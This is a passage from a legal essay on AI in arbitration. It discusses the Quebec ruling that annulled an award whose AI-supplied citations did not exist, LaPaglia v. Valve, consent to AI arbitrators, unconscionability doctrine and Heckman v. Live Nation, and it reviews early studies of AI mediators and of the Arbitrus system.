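The second argument succeeded. Articles 646 and 648 allow annulment if the parties' arbitration procedure was not followed. The health authority pointed out that the use of AI isn't one of the grounds for annulment. The Quebec Superior Court agreed, but held that the procedure includes a decision by the arbitrator whom the parties chose. It relied partly on article 644, which requires arbitrators to keep their deliberations secret, and on the value of writing reasons, quoting an earlier ruling that people often discover a first impression was wrong when they try to justify it.

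The court then went through the footnotes. In his own analysis, Jeanniot had cited:

- an article on time limits, which nobody could find
- three court decisions, whose reference numbers led to unrelated cases
- an arbitral award, which Quebec's legal information service confirmed did not exist.

A real labour decision had a reference number similar to that of the missing award, but it concerned a 30-day limit in a statute. Jeanniot had cited the missing award for a 30-day limit in a contract. These were the only authorities he used to support his conclusions. The other cases in his own award appeared where he summarised the parties' arguments.

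The health authority replied that the court needed an expert witness to find that he had used AI. Sheehan disagreed, because in a civil case the applicants only had to show that it was more likely than not. The authority also cited federal rulings that had upheld immigration decisions made with a program called Chinook. Sheehan answered that the evidence in those cases showed that an officer had made the decision and that Chinook was an Excel-based tool for displaying files.

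He concluded that Jeanniot had delegated his authority and "abdicated" his role of reviewing the result. A breach of procedure doesn't automatically undo an award, so the court also had to weigh its seriousness and its effect on the decision. It found this breach serious and thought it had probably affected the outcome significantly. The court annulled the award, ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator within 60 days and awarded costs. Lapierre, Rollat and Byk Giroux (2026), in *When AI Hallucinates the Law*, discuss the ruling as of early July and mention no appeal.

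### What the Quebec court did not forbid

Sheehan accepted that arbitrators may use researchers, clerks and translators, get help with citations and consult colleagues. He saw nothing inherently wrong with a reliable AI tool. He wrote that an award need not be overturned just because it contains false references or because the arbitrator used AI "as a drafting tool", and that it might stand if the AI's part was minimal or concerned a minor issue. On an ordinary appeal, where judges look for errors in the decision itself, a sound result might stand despite the breach.

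This passage leaves it unclear whether an AI-drafted award is acceptable when the parties haven't agreed to one. Elsewhere in the judgment, Sheehan says that the chosen arbitrator should draft the decision without delegating to third parties. The two passages are consistent if an arbitrator may accept help with the text as long as she controls the reasons. The law firm Gowling WLG reads the judgment in much this way, and sets the limit at the point where something else "takes over the reasoning and writing process".

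The court's two general warnings about AI are less convincing, but its ruling doesn't depend on either. It describes computer programs as following a programmed logic towards a predetermined result, which fits a tax calculator better than a language model. It also says that whatever a user gives an AI tool enters a database and may be shown to other users, but that depends on the product.

Courts outside Quebec could borrow the judgment's reasoning when they review similar awards. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* points out that the procedural ground in article 646 closely mirrors Article V(1)(d) of the New York Convention and the matching provision of the UNCITRAL Model Law.

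### Did the AI decide the case?

According to Mayer Brown, Jeanniot told *Global Arbitration Review* that he had written the award himself, based on his own assessment of the facts and the contract. He said he then asked a legal AI tool to add authorities, without intending to change the substance, and trusted what it gave him.

If that is true, a human decided the case and this was AI-assisted arbitration done badly. The invented cases show that nobody checked the references. They are much weaker evidence about who chose the outcome, because an arbitrator can reach a decision alone and then support it with invented cases. The judgment mentions no testimony from Jeanniot and no records from the tool, so the court was inferring from the citations that the decision had been delegated.

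The court's argument about writing reasons is stronger. Reading real cases before finishing the analysis might change an arbitrator's mind, but he can't learn anything from authorities he asks for afterward.

It is doubtful that Jeanniot would have changed his decision. A proper search should have turned up the Court of Appeal's ruling on 120-day notices, which supported dismissing the claim. He might have needed different reasons, since he treated the deadline as extinguishing the right to sue, and Sheehan thought only a statute could create such a deadline. But another arbitrator had reached a different result on the same question. For Sheehan, it was enough that a party could reasonably believe that checking the cases would have made Jeanniot reconsider, so he didn't try to settle which way a careful arbitrator would have ruled.

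### LaPaglia v. Valve

John LaPaglia took Valve, which runs the online PC game shop Steam, to arbitration. He claimed that its monopoly had raised prices and that it had sold him a defective game. An American Arbitration Association arbitrator, Michael Saydah, ruled for Valve in January 2025.

In *Petition to Vacate Arbitration Award*, LaPaglia's lawyer, Morrow (2025), gave three reasons to vacate the award, and only the last concerned AI. The first was that Saydah had combined LaPaglia's case with those of 22 other customers without the consent of everyone involved, which the contract required. The second was that he had refused to admit an expert report on Valve's market share. The third was that he had "outsourced his adjudicative role" to AI, which Morrow argued exceeded Saydah's powers under section 10 of the FAA.

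The evidence for the third claim was circumstantial. During a break, Saydah had told the parties he used ChatGPT to write a short article about an aviation club. He also said he wanted to finish before a trip to the Galápagos. The hearing had lasted ten days and produced a 2,000-page transcript. He issued a 29-page award 15 days after the last brief, over Christmas and New Year. That is quick, but an arbitrator who sat through the hearing and took notes could write an award in that time.

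Morrow also pointed to statements in the award that nobody had made in the arbitration. One was that Roblox had succeeded with "more mature content like horror elements". Morrow called this untrue, saying Roblox is a children's game without horror, but Roblox is a platform where users publish their own games, and some of the popular ones are horror games. Another was that Sony and Microsoft had become partners in cloud gaming "just last year", though they announced that partnership in 2019. A language model might repeat an outdated article in this way, but a person copying from one might make the same mistake.

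Finally, a law clerk pasted the Roblox paragraph into ChatGPT and asked whether a human or an AI had written it. Its answer was that the awkward phrasing, redundancy and overgeneralisation suggested an AI. This is very poor evidence, because people in a hurry also write awkward and repetitive paragraphs, and the petition gives no error rate for the test. Suppose ChatGPT attributes to AI 80% of the paragraphs that AI wrote and 40% of those that lawyers wrote in a hurry. Its answer would then only double the odds that AI wrote the paragraph, raising a one-in-four suspicion to two in five. The clerk could have checked the test by asking the same question about awards that Saydah wrote before ChatGPT existed.

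Even a perfect AI detector would not have proved that AI decided the dispute, because, as in the Yukos case, the writer of a paragraph may not have made the decision. The complaint that Saydah used facts from outside the record was stronger, because LaPaglia had no chance to answer them, and it didn't depend on whether Saydah had used AI.

Valve's lawyers replied that an arbitrator had recently sanctioned LaPaglia's counsel in the arbitration for submitting authorities that AI had fabricated. They also found that the petition attributed a quotation to an 1853 Virginia case that doesn't contain it. The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, traced the words to an editor's note printed with the case. In the dispute the note describes, the arbitrators had other people examine the accounts and adopted their conclusions without looking at the vouchers, and a court set the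 award aside.

Judge Ruth Bermudez Montenegro dismissed LaPaglia's case on 9 December 2025 without considering any of this. The FAA does not give federal courts jurisdiction over domestic awards, so he needed another basis for it. His original claims included some under federal antitrust law, but LexisNexis' *US District Court dismisses petition to vacate AAA award* (2026) explains that the Supreme Court's *Badgerow* decision stops judges from basing jurisdiction on the dispute underlying a petition. He and Valve were citizens of different states, but the case did not meet the requirement that more than $75,000 be at stake. Few consumer disputes involve that much, so consumers who suspect that an AI decided their case will mostly have to go to state courts.

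### Good drafts and willing parties

Neither case settles what happens if the AI makes no obvious mistakes. Schafler, Howie and colleagues (2026), in *Superior Court of Québec*, suspect that nobody would have noticed Jeanniot's use of AI if the cited cases had been real, and ask whether the award would still have been lawful. By the logic of the Quebec ruling, the award would have been unlawful if he had left the decision to the tool, because the parties were entitled to his judgment, however good the machine's was. But they would have had no evidence that he had done so, and a court might have decided that a well-reasoned award did them no harm.

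This problem will grow as models invent fewer cases. Courts have so far caught arbitrators who used AI carelessly, but better models will make them hard to tell apart from diligent ones.

The cases also don't rule out delegating the decision to AI if both parties agree. Sheehan annulled the award because the parties had chosen Jeanniot to decide. If their contract had allowed him to adopt an AI's answer, he would have been following the agreed procedure. Arbitration Matters' *Arbitrator's use of AI in award undermined arbitral process, justified annulment* concludes that there would then be very little room for annulment.

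In *Fabrication and Delegation*, a speech to an arbitration conference, Andrew Bell, the Chief Justice of New South Wales, distinguishes delegation with consent from delegation without it (Bell 2025). He accepts that consent should defeat an objection to the tribunal under Article V(1)(d), though not necessarily one based on public policy. He also raises the possibility of partial enforcement, if technology could ever show which parts of an award a human wrote. That seems hard to apply. If a human wrote the section on late work and a machine wrote the one on switchboards, part of a $34,000 award could be enforced only if each section supported its own sum.

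### What arbitral bodies advise

Several arbitral bodies have published guidance on AI. They broadly agree that an arbitrator must not delegate the decision, but differ on what she has to tell the parties.

The Chartered Institute of Arbitrators (CIArb), a professional body based in London, is the strictest on delegation. Under guideline 8.2 of its 2025 text, which Arbitration Matters quotes, arbitrators "should not relinquish their decision-making powers to AI". They should also avoid using it for legal analysis, research or interpreting facts if this "could influence procedural or substantive decisions". Taken literally, that rules out most useful research, because arbitrators do research to inform their decisions. Even so, Jeanniot could argue that he complied, since by his account he had already decided when he asked for authorities, so they couldn't influence him.

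The 2024 guidelines of the Silicon Valley Arbitration and Mediation Center (SVAMC) also forbid arbitrators to delegate any part of their personal mandate. Reynolds's article for the center, *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award*, advises verifying every citation and fact, which would have saved Jeanniot.

The SVAMC guidelines treat disclosure of AI use as generally unnecessary, depending on the circumstances, but Reynolds tells arbitrators to disclose AI that materially assists with drafting. Under the American Arbitration Association's 2025 guidance for arbitrators, disclosure likewise depends on whether the tool materially affects the process or the reasoning. CIArb encourages arbitrators to consult the parties about using AI. Consulting them beforehand is the better practice, because a party that learns of the AI only from the award cannot object in time to prevent its use.

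The association's own AI Arbitrator doesn't contradict this advice, because parties opt in to it. LaPaglia had not opted in to anything similar.

These texts don't bind an arbitrator unless the parties or the institution adopt them, but judges may still consult them. Sheehan cited the Canadian Judicial Council's rule that judges may not delegate decisions to a computer program. In September 2026 Quebec's courts went further with guidelines for their own judges, who may use generative AI to correct, rephrase or translate text they have already written, but not to assess evidence, determine the outcome or draft reasons (Lee, 2026, *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision*). An arbitrator who worked under those limits could not produce an AI-drafted award.

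Other courts are more willing to experiment. Bell describes a Frankfurt court that uses an IBM tool to suggest draft judgments in the 10,000 to 15,000 air passenger cases it receives each year. A judge edits each draft and makes the decision. Bell considers starting from an AI's first draft "particularly insidious".

### What makes human review real

He worries that a reviewer who sees the machine's answer first may stop looking for another. Some of the clearest evidence comes from radiology. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. In the main set of 40 scans, the researchers deliberately gave wrong suggestions for 12. Radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the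 least experienced got about 20% right and the most experienced about 45%.

Reading a scan differs from deciding a contract dispute, and a radiologist who picks a category does less than an arbitrator who revises a draft. But the arbitrator may be in a worse position, because a wrong draft award, unlike a wrong category, comes with several pages of fluent reasons for believing it.

People don't always defer to machines, though. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied Virginia judges who received offenders' risk scores before sentencing. The scores influenced sentences, but judges often departed from them, especially to show leniency to young defendants, and appeared to rely on them less over time. Those judges had their own view of the case, and a score is easy to set aside. An arbitrator who first learns about the dispute from an AI's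 draft has no independent view of it, and a draft is harder to set aside than a score.

The mammography experiment also suggests a way to test reviewers. Besides publishing how often its arbitrators change a draft, an institution could give them practice drafts, some with a planted mistake such as a missed cap on deductions, and count how many of the mistakes they catch. No arbitral institution appears to have published such a test.

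Writing down a provisional result before opening the draft should help too, as should asking for two drafts, one for each side. Bell quotes Justice Aidan Xu of Singapore, whose courts have been exploring AI drafts for different outcomes so that judges can test their own reasoning. An arbitrator with two equally fluent awards in front of her, one for Marlow and one for Dunning, can't just agree with the machine and has to go back to the file.

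### Twenty minutes per award

Suppose an institution pays an arbitrator to review AI-drafted awards and allows her twenty minutes for each. At 250 words a minute, she can read 5,000 words, or about a dozen pages. She would read less than half of an award as long as the one in LaPaglia's case and have no time for the transcript.

Marlow's case is smaller. If the draft is eight pages long, she might read it in about fourteen minutes and have six left for the contract, both companies' statements and the inspection reports. She could check that $40,000 less $6,000 is $34,000, but would probably miss the clause capping repair deductions at $2,000 unless the draft mentioned it.

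She could, however, look up five citations in twenty minutes, which would have been enough to discover that Jeanniot's authorities didn't exist. So a reviewer on this schedule can protect an award against the kind of challenge that succeeded in Quebec without deciding the case.

Twenty minutes is plenty for some disputes. If the only question is whether a notice arrived within 90 days, and nobody contests the clause, the arbitrator needs only one page of the contract and two dates. An arbitrator who has already worked through the evidence may also need little time with the final draft. She needs enough time to read whatever could change the result, and that varies too much from case to case for a fixed allowance. Twenty minutes is less than 2% of the 21 hours that Arbitrus's founders thought an efficient human would need for a small case.

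If the parties had been promised that the arbitrator would decide the case herself, a court that followed the Quebec ruling could treat her hurried signature as delegation. The losing party might use her time records as evidence, as Russia used the assistant's in the Yukos case, but an arbitrator paid a flat fee per award may not keep any.

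## What counts as consent to a machine's decision?

Broyde and Mei base their case for AI arbitration on the parties' agreement, which resolves many objections to a machine's decision. But people can agree to arbitration without agreeing to let a machine decide, and those who do agree to a machine may not know which one will be used.

### Four things to agree to

Someone who signs an arbitration clause might be agreeing to any of these:

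- arbitration as such, meaning a private decision in place of a court's
- a provider's rules, including any amendments the provider makes later
- a decision by an AI system of some kind, with or without human review
- a decision by a particular model in a particular version.

The only consent American law clearly requires is an agreement to arbitrate. Section 2 of the FAA requires the agreement to be written. Ordinary contract law requires some act of acceptance after reasonable notice, such as clicking a button beside a link to the terms, but not proof that the customer read them.

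If the clause mentions a provider's rules, courts usually treat those rules as part of the contract. Providers commonly apply the version in force when someone files a case, which may be years after the parties signed. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) work this way, and the association amended them within four months of launching its AI Arbitrator.

No settled rule of American law requires separate consent to AI, but the association asks for it. Under its rules, both parties consent to a "preliminary decision" by the AI Arbitrator, and a human arbitrator then reviews that decision. The claimant accepts the rules on the association's platform, and the respondent has ten business days to accept or refuse. If the respondent refuses, the association moves the case to its ordinary process and refunds the claimant's $2,500. The rules make no exception for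 a respondent whose contract already named the AI Arbitrator, so that respondent can apparently still refuse.

This is generous, but the right to refuse is in the rules, which the association can amend. If the association removed that right in 2028, the new rules would govern a 2026 contract that named the AI Arbitrator.

The American Arbitration Association does not ask parties to agree to a particular model. Neither the rules nor the platform's terms of use, published as *Digital Dispute Resolution Center* (2025), name one. The terms let the association fine-tune its private copy of the model on feedback and de-identified data, so the system could change from one case to the next without anyone announcing a new product. Changes to the terms take effect when the association posts them, and continued use counts as acceptance.

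Fair consent requires more than the law does, but the contract doesn't have to name the model. When parties let an institution choose a human arbitrator, they also sign without knowing who it will be. But they learn her name before she decides, and they can look her up and object. Under the association's AI rules, a party can object to the human reviewer, whom the AI Arbitrator picks from the association's list, and get a replacement. The rules give no similar right to object to the model.

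In a fair process, the contract should state plainly that an AI system will make or propose the decision and whether a human will review it. Before the case begins, the parties should learn which version of the model will be used and how it has performed in tests, and have a chance to object.

### Two firms that agree after the dispute

Suppose that Dunning has already withheld the $40,000 when Marlow proposes the AI Arbitrator. Consent in a commercial dispute is rarely stronger than this, because both companies know how much is at stake, what evidence they have and what a quick decision is worth to them, and Dunning is free to refuse.

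The consent process is weakest in how it describes what the companies are accepting. Each company must confirm on the platform that the AI's outputs are "informational and non-determinative", and someone relying on that phrase might not expect the system to propose a winner. The consent should still hold, because the terms mention the draft award elsewhere and a business with doubts can ask questions or log out.

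### When the provider changes the model

Suppose Marlow and Dunning agreed to a provider's AI system in their original contract, and the provider replaced the model two years later, before the switchboard dispute arose. Dunning objects that it never agreed to the new model.

If the contract referred to whatever system the provider was using at the time of the dispute, Dunning accepted the risk that the model would change. A court would probably reach the same result if the contract named only the product, since people expect software to change. The new model may well be better than the old one.

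Even an improved model can change a party's chance of winning. Suppose the provider ran both versions on 100 old construction disputes and they agreed on the winner in 92. In seven of the other eight, the new version ruled for the general contractor. It might be as accurate overall as the old one, but Marlow would have a worse chance of winning than when it signed. Marlow couldn't discover this alone, so a provider that changes its model should publish such a comparison and let either party withdraw if the results differ substantially.

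Naming an exact version in the contract creates a different problem, because the provider may retire it. Courts have already dealt with human arbitration contracts whose named forum became unavailable. The National Arbitration Forum handled 214,000 debt-collection cases in 2006, according to Horton, but stopped taking them after regulators found that it had extensive ties to the collection industry. Many contracts still named it. In *Khan v. Dell* (2012), the Third Circuit allowed a court to appoint a substitute under section 5 of the FAA. In *Ranzy v. Tijerina* (2010), the Fifth Circuit refused to allow one, because it considered the choice of that forum essential to the agreement. A contract that requires a specific version of a model risks the same refusal unless it also names a fallback.

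### A shopper and a job applicant

A shopper buys $60 headphones online and clicks "I agree". The terms require disputes to go to arbitration under a provider's rules. A year later the provider amends its consumer rules so that an AI system decides small claims, and then the headphones break.

The company would argue that she accepted the rules by clicking, that the rules included amendments, and that one of the amendments covered AI. Each step has some support in contract law, but together they treat a click on a page that never mentioned AI as consent to a machine's decision. A prominent notice would prevent the surprise but wouldn't give her much choice. Horton cites a finding that 81% of the hundred largest American companies had arbitration clauses in their consumer contracts, so another shop might well have the same terms.

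The shopper doesn't choose the arbitration provider, either. According to Law360's *Arbitration Assoc. Wants Consumers' Monopoly Suit Tossed*, consumers have accused the American Arbitration Association of monopolising the market for consumer arbitration. The association has asked a federal court in Arizona to dismiss the case, arguing that the consumers want to hold it liable for contracts it never entered into. Whether or not that argument has merit in antitrust law, a provider can rewrite the rules that bind a shopper without having promised her anything.

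The job applicant may read her contract more carefully, but refusing the clause probably means losing the job. Horton cites an estimate that such clauses covered 60 million American workers outside unions. She also has to decide before she knows what the dispute will be. If her employer later miscounts her overtime, she might be happy for a machine to check the time sheets. If her manager gives a false reason for firing her, she might want a person to question him. A clause she signs on her first day can't separate these cases, while a choice after the dispute arises could. (European data-protection law sets its own conditions for consent to automated decisions.)

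### Horton's forecast

Horton predicts that AI decision-makers will come into use through clauses like these rather than through the courts. A company could require AI in its contract or adopt a provider's rules that require it.

He argues that the usual legal objections to AI judges have little force against AI arbitrators. The U.S. Constitution requires federal judges to swear an oath and receive a salary, which assumes that they are human, but it has no such rule for arbitrators. A court that issued unexplained judgments might violate due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, but that guarantee restrains the government, and courts have held that private arbitration involves no government action. Unexplained judgments would also leave later courts without precedents to follow, but arbitration is usually private and rarely produces precedents.

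Horton is right about what the law forbids, but the law exempts arbitrators from these duties largely because the parties chose to leave the courts. It is doubtful that the shopper meaningfully chose this, so the lack of a constitutional barrier makes her consent more important.

Horton expected companies to start with simple, repetitive cases, such as debt collection and disputes over whether a worker is an employee or an independent contractor. A Canadian program called Blue J, built from 600 tax-court opinions, asked 21 questions about a worker's job and predicted the classification correctly more than 90% of the time. Horton thought harder cases were a long way off. Language models have since made many of those cases feasible, so companies have a wider choice than he assumed.

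His forecast is strongest on cost. After the Supreme Court let companies use arbitration clauses to ban class actions, lawyers for consumers and workers began filing thousands of individual claims at once, which is called mass arbitration. Providers often charged the company about $1,500 per claim before anyone decided it. JAMS asked Uber for $18 million to handle some 12,500 claims. Amazon faced 75,000 claims and dropped its consumer arbitration clause in 2021. An AI system could decide each claim separately without the company having to pay thousands of human arbitrators.

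Companies would therefore gain from lower fees, and providers would have a new product to sell them. Companies that arbitrate often might also win more of their cases. Horton's earlier research with Andrea Cann Chandrasekher found that the businesses appearing most often before a provider were more likely to win than those appearing once. He suspects that experience partly explains this and that AI could widen the gap. A company with a thousand cases before the same system can learn which arguments work on it, an advantage the shopper with one case doesn't have.

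The forecast has not come true so far at the American Arbitration Association, whose AI Arbitrator is still limited to business disputes.

### Would cheap decisions help claimants?

Supporters of AI arbitration reply that most people with small claims now get no decision. Horton cites research showing that AT&T, with as many as 165 million customers, faced fewer than 100 arbitrations a year between 2010 and 2019. Consumer cases at the American Arbitration Association took an average of 255 days and cost about $4,000 in fees. A shopper with a dispute over $60 headphones wouldn't spend that much, so the realistic alternative to a machine's decision is to give up. Horton himself opposes a national ban, partly because AI could bring more disputes into the system.

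This is a good argument for small claims, but it assumes that the fees are what stops people. Companies already pay almost all of them, and Horton reports that the median fee for individuals was $0 in several kinds of case. The shopper stays away because $60 isn't worth an evening of paperwork, because no lawyer can earn a living from it, or because she doesn't know she can file. A cheaper decision mainly saves the company money unless filing also becomes quick and easy. (The association's current AI service, at $2,500 a claim, is no use to her at all.)

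Cheap decisions would also weaken mass arbitration. Suppose 10,000 customers each claim $100 and half of them deserve to win. The company owes $500,000, but at $1,500 per claim it must pay $15 million in fees to arbitrate them all, so it has a strong reason to settle. If an AI system charged $10 per claim, the fees would fall to $100,000 and the company could afford to fight every case. Fees of thirty times the amount owed are hard to defend, but without that pressure to settle, lawyers might stop organising such claims, and the 5,000 customers with good cases might again get nothing.

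The access argument also supports offering people an AI decision more than it supports imposing one. A company could promise in advance to accept the machine's decision and let the customer choose between the machine and a human once a dispute arises. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service is similarly one-sided, because its final decisions bind a financial firm only if the customer accepts them. If AI decisions are as good for customers as supporters believe, many customers should choose them.

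### How unconscionability works

A customer or worker who can't negotiate a clause can still ask a court to strike it down. The main ground is unconscionability, a defence against terms that are unfair both in how one side imposed them and in what they require. Section 2 of the FAA preserves it along with other general contract defences.

California courts, which have developed the doctrine of unconscionability furthest, require a challenger to show two kinds of unfairness. Procedural unconscionability concerns how the contract was made, such as whether the challenger lacked a real choice or a term was buried in dense text. Substantive unconscionability concerns terms that are too harsh or one-sided. A challenger who has strong proof of one kind needs less proof of the other.

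A clause that introduced AI through a later amendment would be weak on procedure. The use of a machine probably wouldn't be enough to make the clause unfair in substance. The shopper would have a better case if only the company could choose the model, see its earlier decisions or appeal. The terms would probably be upheld if they described the AI plainly, charged her nothing and let both sides appeal to a human. The doctrine is harder to apply when the model itself is one-sided, because a judge would need evidence from testing and couldn't rely on reading the terms.

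A court may never decide whether an arbitration agreement is valid, because many contracts leave that question to the arbitrator. If the arbitrator is an AI system, it would rule on the validity of its own appointment. American lawyers call a term that gives the arbitrator this power a delegation clause, though it has nothing to do with an arbitrator delegating a decision to AI. Under *Rent-A-Center v. Jackson* (2010), a court must enforce the clause unless a party challenges that clause specifically.

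Preemption, the rule that federal law displaces conflicting state law, could also defeat her. In *Concepcion*, the Supreme Court held that states can't use unconscionability in ways that interfere with the basic features of arbitration. Horton worries that companies would argue that speed and the choice of decision-maker are among those features, so no state court may call an AI arbitrator unfair. He adds that few judges read the case so broadly, and courts still refuse to enforce clauses that let one side pick the arbitrator. If he is right that the FAA doesn't cover machines, it wouldn't preempt state law here.

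### Heckman v. Live Nation

The Ninth Circuit's *Heckman v. Live Nation Entertainment, Inc.* (2024) shows how broadly courts can apply unconscionability when a company changes the arbitration process after its customers have paid. The arbitrators were human, but Live Nation and its subsidiary Ticketmaster were trying to solve the mass-arbitration problem that Horton expects AI to solve.

In the summer of 2021, expecting thousands of individual claims, the companies became the first to subscribe to New Era ADR, a new arbitration provider. New Era published its mass-arbitration rules later that day, and Ticketmaster added them to its terms eleven days later. In January 2022, four ticket buyers brought a class action alleging that the companies had broken antitrust law.

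The new terms covered past purchases as well as future ones, and merely browsing the site counted as acceptance. Customers who had already paid often had to return to the site to use their digital tickets, so they could hardly avoid the change. New Era's rules then worked like this:

- New Era alone decided which claims to group together, and one arbitrator handled the whole group.
- The arbitrator decided three test cases, and those decisions became precedent for the rest. The proceedings were confidential, so the other customers could lose because of a ruling they had never seen, while Live Nation took part in every test case.
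- Customers had no right to obtain documents from the company. They could file a ten-page complaint, ten files of evidence and about five pages of closing argument.
- Live Nation could appeal if the arbitrator ordered it to change its conduct, but a customer could not appeal if the arbitrator refused to give that order.

The court found the procedural unfairness extreme. It objected that Ticketmaster could change its terms without notice, and it cited a California ruling that an arbitration clause is more oppressive if it ties the arbitration to rules that might change. That reasoning bears directly on any attempt to introduce AI arbitration by amending existing terms. The court also noted that Live Nation's own lawyer had struggled to explain New Era's rules, so an ordinary customer had little hope of understanding them.

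On substance, the court objected to the test cases, the limits on evidence, the one-sided appeal and New Era's control over the choice of arbitrator. It held both the delegation clause and the whole arbitration agreement unconscionable. Live Nation wanted the unconscionable terms removed and the rest enforced. The trial judge had refused, partly because companies might otherwise keep unlawful terms to discourage claims, and the Ninth Circuit upheld that decision.

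The court also gave a separate reason for its decision, that the FAA "simply does not apply" to New Era's mass procedure because Congress in 1925 had in mind arbitration between one claimant and one respondent. California was therefore free to apply its own rule against certain bans on class actions. Judge Lawrence VanDyke would have decided the case on this ground alone. He said a clause that settles disputes by a game of ping-pong wouldn't come under the FAA just because a company called it arbitration.

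Live Nation asked the Supreme Court whether the FAA protects all arbitration agreements or only some. The Court declined to hear the case on 6 October 2025 (Mealey's, *U.S. High Court Won't Decide Live Nation, Ticketmaster's FAA Reach Questions*, 2025). That refusal sets no precedent, but it leaves the appeals court's ruling binding on federal trial courts in nine western states.

### What Heckman means for machines

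Bloomberg Law's *Live Nation Rejected by Supreme Court in Consumer Antitrust Case* summarises the Ninth Circuit's decision in *Heckman* as holding that the FAA doesn't cover forms of arbitration that didn't exist in 1925. A broad reading of that holding would exclude machine arbitrators, but the court's reasoning concerned group proceedings, which the Supreme Court had already distinguished from traditional arbitration. A machine that decides Marlow's claim against Dunning is still deciding between one claimant and one respondent. *Heckman* supports asking what Congress meant in 1925, but it doesn't settle whether the arbitrator must be human.

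Defence lawyers also read the rest of the decision narrowly. Class Defense Blog's *Ninth Circuit holds that arbitration agreement adopting New Era's mass arbitration rules* (2024) argues that it depends on peculiarities of New Era's rules. Later cases give this view some support. Within two months, a federal trial court had enforced another company's mass-arbitration terms (Decter and Devlin, *Update on Heckman v. Live Nation*, 2024). In *Jones v. Starz* (2025), the Ninth Circuit declined to undo JAMS's decision to put thousands of claims before one arbitrator, because the company had not refused to arbitrate. Ticketmaster changed arbitration providers, but a consumer advocate quoted in TicketNews' *Supreme Court Rejects Live Nation Appeal, Forcing It to Face Antitrust Lawsuit* (2025) said that this "doesn't fix the fundamental problem".

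A company could use AI to avoid much of the *Heckman* ruling. New Era relied on test cases because no human could decide thousands of claims separately. Since AI can, a provider could stop grouping claims and applying precedents from test cases, and could then accurately tell a court that each customer had an individual arbitration.

The unfairness might survive in another form. If every claim depends on whether a service fee was lawful, one model will probably give nearly everyone the same answer. The company will see that answer in the first case and can adjust its arguments or settle the rest, while later claimants will know nothing about it. A court that cared about secret test cases in *Heckman* should care about this too. A provider could fix most of the problem by giving every claimant the earlier decisions with the names removed.

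### Clauses that require or exclude AI

Arbitration clauses with "AI" in the title are usually for disputes about AI. The American Arbitration Association's *AAA Clause Drafting* offers a commercial clause "with AI language" that sends disputes about the development, sale or use of AI to arbitration under the ordinary commercial rules. JAMS also has a clause and rules for disputes involving AI systems. Neither clause appoints a machine to decide the dispute. Fortuna's model clause comes closer to doing so, since it names Arbitrus.ai.

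Parties who want an AI decision should therefore write their own clause that names the provider and the system, states whether a human can change the result, and settles what happens if the provider updates or retires the model. Marlow and Dunning might agree to use whichever version the provider offers when one of them files a claim, with a human arbitrator as the fallback.

Excluding AI by contract is harder than it seems. A clause saying that "a human arbitrator shall decide" would still let the arbitrator read an AI's draft and sign it. A stricter clause would require the arbitrator to reach her own decision before seeing any AI-generated proposal, and to write the reasons herself. It should also override any conflicting rule of the provider, including later amendments, and say whether she may use AI for research or translation. Otherwise, a company that only wanted to keep a machine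 from deciding its case could end up in a dispute over whether the arbitrator was allowed to use AI to translate an invoice.

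## Can a machine be competent and neutral?

Even if Marlow and Dunning write a careful clause, they may not know whether the AI system they name decides cases well. They need to find out before they sign, because courts rarely correct awards afterwards. Hardly anyone has tested an AI system on real arbitrations. Researchers have instead used invented disputes, exercises written for judges and questions about contracts. Models have also improved so fast that a study's date matters almost as much as its design.

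### Competence, consistency and impartiality

A competent decision-maker finds the facts that the evidence supports and applies the contract and the law to them correctly. In Marlow's case, an AI system would have to weigh conflicting inspection reports, apply the $2,000 cap on repair deductions and calculate the sum correctly.

A consistent decision-maker gives the same answer to the same case. Researchers can hardly test this on a human arbitrator, because the arbitrator will remember the case the second time. To test an AI system, they can give it the same case twenty times with no memory of earlier runs, reword the case, or switch the order of the parties' briefs, and check whether the answer changes.

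An impartial decision-maker has no stake in the result and ignores facts that shouldn't matter, such as which company is larger. Software has no money at stake, but the company that sells it does.

A system can have one of these qualities without the others. *LLMs on Trial* (2025), a study of sentencing decisions by language models, separates inconsistency from bias, which it defines as a systematic shift in one direction. A system that rules for Marlow on Monday and for Dunning on Tuesday is unreliable, but it doesn't favour either. A system can also be consistent and often wrong. In an experiment on which state's law governed a car accident, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 always chose the state where both parties had lived, which was the right answer in only half the cases.

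### Two early tests

In *Robots in the Middle* (2024), Tan, Westermann and colleagues tested GPT-4o as a mediator in 50 short disputes they had written, over matters such as noisy dogs and undelivered parcels. The model and a human each chose from 13 kinds of intervention and wrote a message to the parties. Evaluators who didn't know which was which rated the model's message at least as good as the human's in 84% of the disputes. They preferred the model's choice of intervention in 22 disputes and the human's in 19.

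The human writers were co-authors of the study, and neither they nor the evaluators had any experience of mediation. They also lost marks for proposing specific solutions or saying who was at fault. An arbitrator has to do both, so the study is weak evidence about arbitration. (*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) has since tested newer AI mediators with American participants.)

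The founders of Arbitrus tested their system by having it decide 100 short scenarios. Language models wrote the scenarios and a brief for each side. The company's researchers found nothing invented in the rulings and no disputed question left unanswered, but they found that two rulings relied on irrelevant legal authorities.

Gandall and colleagues say that Arbitrus performs "just as well as human arbitrators", but no human arbitrator decided any of the 100 cases. The graders also didn't assess whether the right side had won. Gandall and colleagues explain that finding the best answer, rather than a sufficient one, would take much more research, if it is possible at all.

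The graders passed one of the printed rulings on all three counts despite a flaw in its reasoning, which suggests that their grades can miss such errors. Crescent Bay Builders claimed $180,000 from a developer that complained of late and substandard work, much as Dunning does. Arbitrus relied on a Louisiana case in which, by Arbitrus's own summary, an appeal court had ordered further proceedings because the quality of the work was genuinely in dispute. It then wrote that the same kind of dispute, together with doubts about the developer's claims, "necessitate a ruling in favor of Crescent Bay". But a genuine dispute about the facts is a reason to examine the evidence and doesn't by itself justify ruling for the builder.

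The clean record on inventions also doesn't rule out an error rate that would matter at scale. If Arbitrus invented something in 3% of its rulings, it would still get through 100 cases without inventing anything about one time in twenty. At 10,000 awards a year, a 3% rate would mean 300 awards with something invented in them.

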